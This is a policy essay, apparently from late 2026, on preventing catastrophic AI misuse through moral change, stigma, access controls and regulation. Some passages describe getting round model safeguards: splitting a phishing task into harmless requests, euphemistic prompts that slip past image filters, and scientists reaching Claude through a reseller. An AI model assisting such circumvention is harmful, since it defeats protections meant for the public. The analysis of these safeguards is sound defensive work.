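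Persson and Savulescu test the principle further with a thought experiment, the God Machine, which they discuss in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016). The machine is a computer that monitors every human mind. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind within nanoseconds without their noticing. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft. Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will ever build it but think the lives it would save would justify the loss of freedom, whereas Harris calls the machine horrific.

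The God Machine is closer to surveillance than to moral change. It would monitor thoughts, which even Bostrom's freedom tags could not do. Erasing a would-be murderer's plan would not convince them that murder is wrong, and Persson and Savulescu accept that merely blocking bad decisions does not improve anyone's moral motivation. Sparrow (2013) argues in *Better living through chemistry* that the threat to freedom comes from the power the enhancers would hold over the enhanced. On this view, people are less free if someone else controls the machine, even if it never interferes with them.

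Someone would also have to decide what counts as moral. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, found no consensus in the literature on any relevant aspect of the proposal. Persson and Savulescu favour a demanding morality that extends full concern to all sentient beings and gives equality a large place in justice, but many people reject it. This disagreement matters because the proposed treatments act on broad dispositions such as altruism, so whoever designs them has to decide how much altruism people should have and towards whom. It would matter little if a treatment could remove only the desire to commit mass murder, because almost everyone already condemns that.

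Andersson thinks the plan undermines itself because, if people are too morally flawed to handle modern technology, they are also the ones who would have to write the policies for enhancement and run the programme. Persson and Savulescu call this the bootstrapping problem and admit that it creates a risk of misuse, but they think doing nothing is riskier. Readers of Andersson's essay pointed out that parents and teachers have moral flaws too, and people do not give up moral education for that reason. Still, a bad lesson is easier to ignore than a drug, and a government could give the same drug to a whole generation before anyone knew its long-term effects.

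### Enhancement for volunteers

The bioethicist Vojin Rakić and the astronomer Milan Ćirković accept that the danger is real but reject compulsion. In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (2016), they argue that preventing the worst catastrophes by conventional means would require strong global surveillance and coordination, both of which reduce freedom. Illegal biology laboratories, for instance, are easy to hide and move, so finding them would require drastic intrusions into privacy. A future totalitarian state might also last longer than past ones because it would have better technology for monitoring and controlling its opponents.

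Rakić and Ćirković therefore see three possible futures: extinction, totalitarian rule, and a world of people who have chosen to become morally better. They consider compulsory enhancement partly totalitarian, because a state that dictates what its citizens may want has taken away something essential to being human. Voluntary enhancement would ideally make people think further ahead and respect one another's liberty. They say this might significantly lower the risk of catastrophe, but do not claim it would guarantee survival.

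Voluntary moral bioenhancement is the most direct alternative to surveillance among the proposals for moral change, but it is least likely to reach the people surveillance is meant to catch, because someone planning an attack has no reason to volunteer. Even well-meaning people may not want the treatment. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, cites the critic Bronstein, who thought the idea "unlikely to find a willing public".

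Incentives might persuade some of them. In a comment on Andersson's essay, one reader imagined employers preferring enhanced police officers, doctors and teachers. As more people in these jobs took the treatment, the rest would find it harder to compete. This might help in the few laboratories where someone could make a dangerous pathogen, because it would cover most of the people with the means. But a laboratory that required the treatment would be controlling access, and its staff would not be entirely free to refuse. Another reader doubted that employers would pay for the right virtues, since many would prefer loyalty to concern for outsiders.

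Rakić and Ćirković also hope that enhancement will eventually produce "post-persons" whose moral judgement is better than ours. They think post-persons would be unlikely to harm ordinary humans, but would be morally justified if they did decide to eliminate us. Even if that is right as ethics, it seems at odds with the plan's aim of avoiding human extinction.

### Could partial uptake protect everyone?

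Gibson suggests that if immoral behaviour spreads from person to person, treating enough volunteers might also improve the behaviour of those who refuse treatment, because they would meet fewer bad examples and more good ones. Vaccination protects unvaccinated people in a similar way. When enough people are vaccinated, an infected person meets too few susceptible people to keep the disease spreading.

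Epidemiologists calculate the necessary coverage from R, the number of people each case would infect if everyone were susceptible. If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects R(1 − p) others. The disease declines when this number is below 1, which means that p must be greater than

1 − 1/R

With R = 3, the threshold is 67 per cent. If the treatment works for 80 per cent of those who take it, 83 per cent of the population must take it. If it works for fewer than two-thirds of them, the threshold cannot be reached even if everyone takes it.

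Gibson gives no estimate of R for immoral behaviour. He assumes that a working treatment exists and that people have agreed on what is moral, and grants that the threshold may be impossible to identify, or so high that only compulsion could reach it. One of his main examples of contagion is research by Foulk and colleagues on rudeness at work, which can pass to people who never met the first rude person. Extending this to acts that could destroy humanity is a very large step, because far more people are willing to be rude to a colleague than to kill millions.

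The model also handles people badly if they develop the motive on their own. Suppose ten people in the world would independently come to want an attack, and each attacker would inspire three more in an untreated population. Suppose too that the treatment always works. Once coverage is above the threshold, each of these originators leads to 1/(1 − R(1 − p)) attackers on average, including the originator. The total depends heavily on whether the originators take the treatment:

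| Share of population treated | Expected attackers if originators volunteer as often as others | Expected attackers if all originators refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 100 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 14 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10 |

If the ten originators refuse treatment, treating everyone else stops them from inspiring others, but they still have the motive themselves. Someone who works alone and didn't get the motive from anyone else is unaffected by how many people around them are immune to it.

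An R of 3 is also implausible for a motive this rare. If everyone who wanted to kill millions passed the wish on to three other people, it would soon be common. Because the motive is rare, R is probably already below 1 most of the time, which makes 1 − 1/R negative and leaves no threshold to reach. Treatment could then only shorten chains of imitation that were going to end anyway. With R = 0.5, each originator leads to an average of two attackers, including the originator. Successfully treating half the population would reduce this to 1.33, a third fewer. That reduction would be worthwhile, but far smaller than the protection a population gets from eradicating measles.

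The standard formula also assumes that people mix at random. Someone attracted to mass violence can look for like-minded people online, so even if 99 per cent of the population were immune, the rest might still find one another. The analogy works better for movements that need many followers. A leader who wants to start a massacre has to recruit ordinary people, and widespread resistance to the idea could leave too few willing to take part.

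Gibson accepts most of this limitation. Herd immunity would not directly stop individuals or small groups, so society would still need police and counterterrorism agencies to stop them, though these agencies could concentrate on the people who remained dangerous. Gibson's argument therefore supports the claim that moral change could reduce the need for surveillance.

### Leaving the attacker without help

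A norm can stop an attack without changing the attacker's mind. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe may need a collaborator with rare skills, a teacher, a supplier or an employer with the right equipment. If those people find the project repugnant, they can refuse to help, and some will report it. They are mostly ordinary people who care about their reputations and consciences, so a norm can influence them far more easily than it can influence the would-be attacker.

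Stigma can make it much harder to recruit helpers. Suppose a plot requires three helpers, and each person the plotter asks has an independent 50 per cent chance of agreeing. The plotter has a 12.5 per cent chance of recruiting the first three people asked. If stigma lowers each person's chance of agreeing to 10 per cent, the plotter's chance falls by a factor of 125, to 0.1 per cent. Asking people also risks exposure. If one person in five would go to the police, a plotter who approaches ten people has an 89 per cent chance of being reported. Real plotters have better odds because they approach people they already trust.

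All of these benefits disappear if the plotter needs no help from other people, and AI weakens the argument most by reducing the need for such help. In the case Anthropic described, the criminals who stole data from a software provider's customers used AI agents for nearly all of the break-in. Each task an AI system takes over is one less that requires a human who might object. The helpers whom stigma could still influence are then further removed from the attack: the people who build capable models, release them without safeguards or sell access to them.

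The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has worked out how stigma might affect those people. In his essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), he wanted to estimate whether anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work) by 2043. He predicted that unemployment, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence could set off public outrage, which would cut off four things the industry needs.

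Miller argues that stigma could first drive away AI researchers, who are used to high status and, unlike scientists in long-controversial fields, have had little practice at living with public hostility. Many could move to other well-paid technical work. Investors might leave next, as some already avoid tobacco and weapons companies. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, legal advice and office space might refuse to deal with AI companies for fear of sharing the stigma. Finally, public condemnation would make laws and international agreements easier to adopt. Miller cites the bans on chemical weapons and human cloning as cases in which moral revulsion came before regulation.

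In that essay he took no position on whether a backlash would be good, but he has since come to advocate one. He argues that people who believe the AI industry is endangering everyone's children should say openly that those who lead it, fund it and work in it are doing evil. Companies can pay their staff enough to quiet their doubts, but critics can make the work less prestigious without waiting for a treaty. He would later let those who leave regain respectability by exposing what their former employers are doing.

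Miller targets the development of advanced AI as a whole, which is much broader than catastrophic misuse. His mechanism could serve a narrower norm, such as one against releasing the weights of a model that can help someone make a pandemic pathogen. That norm would have to bind perhaps a few dozen organizations with public reputations, which is far easier than reaching every potential attacker among 8 billion people. I think this is the most promising role for moral change in preventing catastrophic misuse. But one developer that ignores the norm can still undo the restraint of all the others, at least for the capabilities its model has, because nobody can recall an open-weight model.

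Critics of Miller doubt that stigma would be strong enough. Cryptocurrency and gene editing have provoked plenty of moral outrage, but large communities still work on both. The stigma might have to be nearly universal, like the one against incest, to stop companies from finding willing staff. One commenter on Miller's *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* also predicted that the public reaction would not be targeted correctly or coordinated globally enough to make a real difference.

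Condemning people can also alienate those whose help the critics want. When Miller made his case for stigma in an online debate, an alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that the discussion did not make him want to engage with people who held such views. Another participant suggested calling the work evil without calling every worker evil, so that employees could change their minds without first accepting that they were monsters. That seems the better approach if the aim is to get employees to report dangerous projects, since they must be willing to talk to the people they would report to.

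### Is a norm forming?

There are signs that moral concern about AI is growing. In October 2025, several Nobel laureates and celebrities signed a statement about the dangers of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people (The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, 2025). In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a formal letter on Church teaching, so the subject is now part of the moral instruction of a very large religious community.

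The World also described the general public as seeing AI as a threat to human existence. Such unease could become the basis of a norm, but it is not yet a norm because it does not specify which acts are wrong.

The opinion that AI is developing too fast does not specify which acts are forbidden or who should refrain from them. Someone who holds it because of job losses can still use a chatbot every day and admire a cousin who works at an AI company. Two people who hold it can disagree about whether releasing model weights is reckless or generous.

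Pollsters could test whether a norm exists by asking people about particular acts. Would they refuse a well-paid job at a company that released a dangerous model without safeguards? Would they think less of a friend who took it, and do they expect their other friends to feel the same? Would they report a colleague who was helping strangers get around a model's restrictions on biology? If most people answered yes to questions like these, that would be evidence of a norm, and the evidence would be stronger if they also acted that way.

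A norm against releasing dangerous models would also have to spread internationally. The Chinese developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, for example, would feel little pressure from a stigma that existed only in the West.

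## The case for controlling access to dangerous AI

A norm against releasing dangerous models would have to bind only a few dozen organizations, few enough for a government to regulate. Someone who wants to use AI to make a pathogen needs a capable model, computers to run it on and a supplier of DNA. If a small number of companies provide each of these, society can place checks there and leave everyone else alone. Pharmacies already control dangerous drugs this way, by requiring a prescription rather than monitoring customers at home or trying to improve their character.

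Access control limits the number of empowered actors in the expected-attackers formula. As long as only a few thousand people have the means to cause a catastrophe, the risk stays low even if no one's morals improve. Keeping the number that low is difficult because AI gives more people the means.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) breaks a misuse down into steps called the Misuse Chain. An attacker obtains the necessary AI and other capabilities, then carries out the attack. The attack does harm, and society responds. Governments and companies can restrict the capabilities, limit the harm or punish the attacker.

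Supporters of access controls concede that restricting capabilities is often imprecise, because those who impose the restrictions know little about each user's intentions. A question about the best ways to hack a certain network could come from a thief or from the network's security staff. For similar reasons, the police mostly look for people who have committed crimes rather than restrict the sale of ordinary tools.

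In their view, restrictions make more sense when later measures don't work well enough, when the harm is large, and when the restriction can single out misuse. They give nuclear weapons as an example of later measures failing. Cities are hard to defend against nuclear attack and relying on retaliation is dangerous, so states try to keep others from getting the weapons. The harm from catastrophic AI misuse is easily large enough, and punishment comes too late to help, especially against people it doesn't deter. The argument is therefore mostly about whether restrictions can target misuse without also stopping a great deal of useful work.

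Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

value ratio = (number of misuses × average harm) / (number of legitimate uses × average value)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught × effect on each) / (share of legitimate uses caught × effect on each)

Multiplied together, they give the harm that a restriction prevents divided by the benefit it destroys, so a restriction is worthwhile if the product is above 1. (Their verbal definition of the targetedness ratio is upside down, but the formula works this way round.)

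Suppose a filter on biology questions receives one misuse for every million legitimate questions. It blocks 90 per cent of misuses and 1 per cent of legitimate questions, which gives it a targetedness ratio of 90, and blocking a question removes all its harm or value. Because misuse is so rare, the filter still blocks 10,000 legitimate questions for each misuse it receives. If answering a legitimate question is worth $10, the filter is worthwhile only if the average misuse would do more than about $111,000 of damage. A pandemic would do many times that much damage, but a scam email would almost always do less. If legitimate users could apply for an exemption and recover nine-tenths of what they lost, the threshold would fall to about $11,000.

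The paper's own cases support the same conclusion. In 2021, two researchers reversed the scoring of a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity. Running on a 2015 laptop, the program listed over 40,000 toxic molecules within hours, including some it predicted would be deadlier than known nerve agents. Anderljung and Hazell would put such programs behind an online interface that filters out highly toxic results, with an approval process for scientists working on antidotes. They think controls on chemical ingredients and synthesis companies probably matter even more. They are much less hopeful about phishing, because fraudulent emails look so much like marketing emails that a model can't refuse to write one kind without often refusing the other.

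### Controls on the model

In a staged release, the developer gives a new model to a few organizations first and widens access later. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the American government has since adopted a voluntary version. An executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 directs agencies to design a framework for working with developers before a powerful model goes to "trusted partners", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA will develop benchmarks to determine which models qualify (Roll Call, 2026). Developers could submit a model to the government up to 30 days before those partners receive it. Mondaq notes that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

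No law forces anyone to take part, but everyone outside the chosen group has to wait, including small organizations that may badly need the protection. The developer collects little information beyond its partners' identities and how they use the model. While the restriction lasts, it stops nearly all outside attackers, even very determined ones. It fails if someone at a partner organization abuses their access, or if a competitor offers an equally capable model to everyone.

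Once a model is on general sale, the developer can still check who its customers are. Banks call this "know your customer". The developer asks for a name, an employer and perhaps an identity document, and checks them against lists of known fraudsters, suspected terrorists and sanctioned organizations. A trusted-user programme goes further by letting vetted people, such as biologists at a recognized institute, ask questions that the model refuses to answer for others. These checks require customers to give up their anonymity and let the company keep sensitive documents about them.

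These checks deter impulsive people and stop those with a record or no plausible reason to ask. They do little against a first offender with good credentials. All five biological cases that Anthropic published involved working scientists, whom a vetting programme is designed to admit. Customers can also hide their identity by using somebody else's account, as did the virologists who reached Claude through a reseller.

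Refusals apply to everybody. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and add filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. The system has to process the content of every request, though nobody has to keep a record of it. When Anderljung and Hazell tested OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2023, it declined to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A filter could also miss a violent picture if someone asked for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Filters have improved since then, but they can still block harmless requests and miss harmful ones.

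In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that better filters will never solve the problem of misuse, because harm depends on context that the model lacks. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask a model to summarize an employee's public posts and then to write a persuasive email. Each request is harmless by itself, and only the attacker's own program connects them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals make misuse harder for casual attackers.

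Their argument is strong for phishing and ordinary hacking but weaker for pandemics. Few requests for help in making a virus spread more easily are innocent, and the formula implies that society can tolerate refusing most of those too. The developer could also judge a user's whole pattern of requests, as Anderljung and Hazell suggest, and cut off people who keep asking for suspicious things. This would make the restriction more precise, but it would require more surveillance of customers.

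All these controls work only if the model stays on the developer's computers. A company therefore has to protect the weights from theft by restricting which employees can reach them, logging what those employees do and limiting how much data can leave the building. These measures burden a few thousand staff, who chose the job. Good security can stop ordinary criminals and most disloyal employees, but a state's intelligence service is much harder to stop. Carelessness can also let a model out without any break-in. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

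### Controls on chips and DNA

Training a leading model takes a large cluster of specialized chips that few companies make. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of such chips to China, and cloud companies already check some customers against sanctions lists. A government could extend those checks to anyone renting a very large amount of computing power. Ordinary people would hardly notice these rules, because they coerce chip makers, cloud companies and their biggest customers. The rules require data on who bought the chips, where the chips are and how much computing each customer rents.

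These controls can stop or slow a group that needs to train its own powerful model, but they do much less against someone running a model that already exists. They would have been useless against the drug-discovery program, which ran on an old laptop. Chips can also reach forbidden buyers through intermediaries. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

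Progress in algorithms weakens the controls even if no chip is diverted. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Chinese developers have continued to release models only months behind American ones, although nobody knows how far behind they would be without the export rules.

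Screening DNA orders requires no control over AI. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks that the customer is a genuine laboratory with a reason to want it. The burden falls on the companies and their customers. The company learns the sequence, the buyer's name and institution, and the delivery address, but nobody has to read the buyer's conversations with a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor think that procurement and screening are the best places to address AI's biological risks, because the same defences work whether the attacker's information came from AI or from a library.

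Screening can stop people who know what they want to make but can't make the DNA themselves. It fails if the supplier doesn't screen, the buyer has the equipment to make the DNA, or the sequence doesn't match anything in the database. AI can make dangerous sequences harder to detect. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that screening software missed many AI-altered versions of dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. That's a good result for a database check, but an attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to find a version the software misses.

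Access control can put several obstacles in front of someone trying to make a pathogen, including checks on DNA orders. Cyberattacks have no equivalent step, so access control against hackers depends almost entirely on restricting the model.

### The law in December 2026

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging that developers of the most capable models should write and publish safety frameworks explaining how they will assess and reduce severe risks. Three American states have passed laws requiring this. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) sets out the duties in New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the first state requirement for annual independent audits. The EU's AI Act places comparable duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

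| Law | When it applies | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
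| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft |

The EU has postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those rules mainly concern AI in sensitive settings such as hiring, so the delay has little bearing on catastrophic misuse.

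At the federal level, most commitments are voluntary. Major developers have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluate models before release for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight (Mascellino, 2026).

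The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to convene the boards' committees by the end of January.

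Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord concerns auditors and technical standards, but it relies on shame to punish a breach, which makes it closer to a moral norm than to access control.

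Congress is considering something firmer. Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals, none of which is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. In effect, this would formalize what the administration already does.
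- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Developers would have to meet federal safety standards, and CAISI could limit how fast their models' capabilities grew.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, unlike the summer's draft Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state rules on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The original FRONTIER Act was also intended to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

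The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses a similar plan, warns that a requirement for approval would be effective only to the extent that CAISI can test every new model. It adds that because there are roughly five leading laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

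Nearly all of these rules and proposals bind developers. None of the duties in the table specifically requires a developer to find out who its customers are, though one may adopt identity checks to reduce its risks. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers unintended actions that models take against third parties, so it would not obviously cover harm that a user deliberately caused.

Few current rules apply directly to users. The June executive order directs agencies to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks, but prosecution comes only after the attack. A government could go further by requiring everyone to show identification before using a capable model, or by making it a crime to possess the weights of a dangerous one. A ban on possession would be hard to enforce without searching people's computers, which would bring back the surveillance that access control was supposed to replace.

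### When anyone can download the weights

The main objection to access control is that it stops working once someone publishes a sufficiently dangerous open-weight model. Staged release, identity checks and refusals all depend on the developer controlling how people use the model, and the developer loses that control when the weights become public. The protection therefore depends on the least careful developer with a sufficiently capable model.

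The number of such developers grows as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 56 models, from 29 organizations, trained with more computing power than GPT-3. If 29 organizations could one day build a dangerous model, and each had an independent 3 per cent chance per year of publishing or losing the weights, the chance of at least one doing so within a year would be 59 per cent. Even if most countries required safeguards, some would probably be more permissive, and a developer in one of those countries could supply the whole world.

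After that, restrictions on hosted models would still inconvenience honest users, while serious attackers would go elsewhere. If nine out of ten blocked attackers switched to the open model, the filter on biology questions would prevent a tenth as much harm and still turn away the same 10,000 honest users. The filter would then be justified only if the average misuse were ten times as damaging. A filter against pandemics could still be justified, since the tenth attacker might give up, but it would no longer serve its purpose of keeping the number of empowered actors small.

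Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that nonproliferation, meaning any policy that confines powerful AI to a few actors, makes society less safe. Malicious groups can ignore licensing rules, and well-funded ones can train their own models. Everyone who relied on the restriction is unprepared when a model's weights leak. Concentration also means that a flaw in one widely used model affects every product that uses it. Defenders, too, lose tools they need to find weaknesses in their own systems.

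Their alternative still includes a good deal of access control. For instance, they want to restrict dangerous biological materials and equipment, and screening customers who buy DNA is one such restriction. These controls still work after an open-weight model is released because they don't depend on controlling the model. A cloud company could also check people who rent the hardware to run a very large open-weight model, at least until smaller ones become equally dangerous. The objection is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

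### Using the delay

Even if access controls on models eventually fail, they might hold long enough for society to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues call for adaptation that reduces the harm from an AI capability without changing what the AI can do or who has it. Society can make an attack harder to carry out, block its first effects or limit the damage that follows. To protect a power grid, for example, governments could cooperate to detect and prosecute attackers, and engineers could use AI to find and repair weaknesses. Hospitals could keep backup power, and cities could practise restarting the grid.

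Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions on models, and they recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. Defenders could use the most capable hosted models to find and fix flaws before attackers had open-weight models that could exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor also hope AI will favour defenders, who can probe their own systems before attackers do, but they want as many defenders as possible to have powerful models.

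Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months, according to the latest estimates. If Epoch AI's 7-month estimate is right, the best open-weight model of October would have been level with the best hosted models of March or April, about when Anthropic began Project Glasswing. The estimate isn't precise enough to show whether that model had caught up with Mythos Preview. Defenders also benefit fully from the delay only if they can use the hosted model from the start, and a small water company that has to wait for general release may have lost months already.

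How much protection the delay gives depends on how quickly defenders repair what they find. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, the share still unfixed after L months is

2<sup>−L/h</sup>

Using 4 and 7 months for L gives:

| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | Unfixed after 4 months | Unfixed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

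The repair speeds in the table are assumptions. A large software company might manage the fastest, while a hospital with old equipment and no security staff could be slower than any of them. AI can speed up the search for flaws, as it did for Project Glasswing's partners, but somebody still has to write each repair and install it on every affected machine. An attacker may need only one flaw, and even at the fastest repair speed, about 80 of every 10,000 would remain after seven months.

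Narayanan and Kapoor provide some of the best evidence for this concern, although they mean to reassure readers that AI won't transform society overnight. They argue that organizations adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are costly, just as factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. But an attacker can adopt a new model in an afternoon, while a hospital needs a budget, a contractor and a time when it can safely switch off the old system. If defences spread as slowly as they describe, a delay of 4 to 7 months is far too short for most organizations to adopt them. Their proposal to give defenders incentives to adopt AI would partly address this, and governments could concentrate on the systems whose failure would kill the most people.

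Some defences against biological attacks take longer to develop than the delay lasts. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization, and nobody can develop a vaccine in advance against a pathogen that an attacker has yet to design. But governments could use the delay to stockpile good masks, improve the monitoring of new diseases and bring more DNA suppliers into screening. These measures also help against natural pandemics, so they would be worth having even if no attack came.

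Legislation is also slow compared with the delay between hosted and open-weight models. Hashim and colleagues consider time the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If the present delay continues, open-weight models will match today's best public hosted models by the summer of 2027. Even if Congress passed the bill in January, most of its rules would take effect about a year after that summer.

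## How fast and how widely moral norms have changed

Access controls may delay the free release of a dangerous AI model by some months. Moral reform usually takes decades, though it has sometimes happened sooner than reformers expected. In the 1890s, reform-minded Chinese women thought that footbinding "could only be given up by degrees", but a generation later it had largely ended. Even when a norm changes quickly, though, many people may not follow it. Every country has now abolished slavery in law, but tens of millions still work under coercion.

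A norm against catastrophic misuse would have to form before the ability to cause a catastrophe spreads, and nearly everyone with that ability would then have to follow it. The historical evidence is much more encouraging about how fast norms can change than about how widely people follow them.

### How long reforms took

| Change | Start | Turning point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade | 1787: campaigners form a national committee | 1807: Parliament bans the trade | 20 |
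| Slavery in British colonies | 1787: the same committee | 1833: Parliament votes to free the slaves in stages | 46 |
| Legal slavery worldwide | 1787: the same committee | 1981: Mauritania becomes the last country to abolish it | 194 |
| Footbinding in Dingxian, northern China | Women born in 1899: 94% had bound feet | Women born after 1919: none did | 20 |
| Duelling in Britain | 1829: the prime minister fights a duel | 1852: last fatal duel in England | 23 |
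| US support for same-sex marriage | 1996: 27% | 2011: 53% | 15 |

The Dingxian figures come from a sociologist's survey, which was Mackie's main evidence of sudden change in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). He writes as if the share of the whole population with bound feet fell from 94 per cent in 1899 to zero in 1919, which cannot be right, because many older women with bound feet were still alive. Big Think's *How to Change Society* gives the data by year of birth, which makes more sense. Mothers began binding a girl's feet when she was about six to eight, so the custom collapsed in Dingxian between roughly 1905 and 1927. That is still very fast for a practice about a thousand years old.

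Most of these reforms took longer than their start dates suggest. According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, most Britons had long considered slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, yet no significant group wanted to do anything about it before the early 1780s. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, in Asterisk, interviews a historian of abolition who has studied this gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it. Even after campaigners organized, the House of Commons narrowly defeated abolition bills six times between 1795 and 1805. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 then made the slaves work as "apprentices" for several more years, until another round of petitions persuaded Parliament to free them in 1838.

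Duelling also persisted even though it was illegal and the churches had condemned it for centuries. A gentleman who refused a challenge lost the respect of other gentlemen. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought the Earl of Winchilsea over an insult. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in his 2010 book *The Honor Code* that duelling ended when it stopped bringing honour. Newspapers mocked duellists, and once tradesmen took up the practice, it no longer set gentlemen apart. In 1844 the British army revised its rules to say that an honourable man could apologize for an insult, which let officers avoid a duel without looking like cowards.

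The best measurements are for same-sex marriage. In the polls collected by Gallup (2026), support among American adults first passed 50 per cent in May 2011, briefly fell back, and peaked at 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. It has since fallen three years running, to 65 per cent in May 2026. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so a six-point drop is only just larger than chance might produce, but the steady decline makes chance less likely. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) report that support is still falling among Republicans, of whom 37 per cent now favour legal recognition, compared with 87 per cent of Democrats. The share of Americans who think changing one's gender is morally acceptable has also fallen, from 46 per cent in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2026.

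Same-sex marriage is also an easier case than catastrophic misuse because people who changed their minds only had to stop objecting to other couples' weddings, and the third who still object cannot undo anyone's marriage on their own. A norm against mass killing has to stop people from acting, and if a third of people rejected it, one capable person among them would be enough to make it fail.

The reforms in the table are also a biased sample, because all of them succeeded. Mackie compares footbinding with infibulation, the most severe form of female genital cutting, which leaves only a tiny vaginal opening. Infibulation had survived colonial rule, schooling and legal bans, and one educated Sudanese person thought that ending it would take up to 300 years. Harmful norms also seem able to take over as quickly as good ones. Infibulation was still spreading in parts of Sudan, and in the town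 of Nyertete it had become universal within 20 years of its arrival, because poorer families adopted it to make their daughters more acceptable to high-status newcomers.

### Why some norms collapse suddenly

Mackie uses the economist Thomas Schelling's theory of conventions to explain why footbinding persisted and then ended abruptly. A convention is a practice that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Swedes, for example, drove on the left until one morning in September 1967, when the whole country switched to the right at once. Even if every Swede had preferred the right, anyone who switched alone would have risked a crash.

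Footbinding depended on the marriage market in much the same way. Parents believed that a respectable family would not accept a bride with natural feet, so even parents who disliked the custom inflicted it on their daughters. Mackie found signs of the same pattern in a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. About 60 per cent of both the women and the men thought female genital cutting should end, but 66 per cent of the women and half of the men planned it for their daughters.

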